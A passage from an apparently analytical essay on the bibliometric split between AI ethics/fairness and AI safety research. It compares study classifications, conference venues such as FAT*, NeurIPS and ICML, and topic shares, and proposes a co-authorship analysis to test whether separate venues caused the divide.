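The studies disagree on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro checked 4,317 papers that were also in Roytburg and Miller's collection. They had put 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers under ethics, but only 27% of the safety papers under safety. They had classed most of the other safety papers as work on ordinary reliability or general machine learning. CSER could count every paper at the Barcelona workshop as AI safety because of the same ambiguity.

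### Did separate venues cause the split?

Fairness and safety research had separate origins, and the two fields already had separate organisers and mostly separate funders before FAT* opened.

FAT/ML and the four safety workshops never met at the same conference in the same year. In August 2017, one group met in Halifax and the other in Sydney, within days of each other. A doctoral student interested in both would have had to choose, and so might have made few contacts in the other group.

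However, the two fields have stayed separate despite sharing conferences. Two-thirds of the ethics papers in Silva and Oduro's sample appeared at the general conferences, as did nearly all the safety papers. The share of ethics papers at specialised ethics conferences fell from 40% in 2020–22 to 32% in 2023–25, so ethics researchers have not been moving to separate conferences.

But almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML are about privacy, while FAccT and AIES have far more on governance, accountability and the participation of affected people. Three ethics conferences publish only 2.5% of all the papers, but more than half of those that focus on race. So safety researchers who attend only NeurIPS and ICML will meet ethics researchers who prove theorems and run benchmarks, but few who interview people or study institutions. Unlike NIPS, FAT* gave the latter reviewers who understood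 their methods, but it probably also made them easier for everyone else to ignore.

The split therefore seems to have come before the separate venues, which probably deepened it. None of the three studies can confirm this, because two begin in 2020 and the third has no ethics papers from before 2018. A proper test would map co-authorship from about 2012 to see whether collaboration between the groups fell after FAT* began. It would also need to compare them with another pair of fields, such as computer vision and language processing, because researchers in any field mostly write papers with others in that field.
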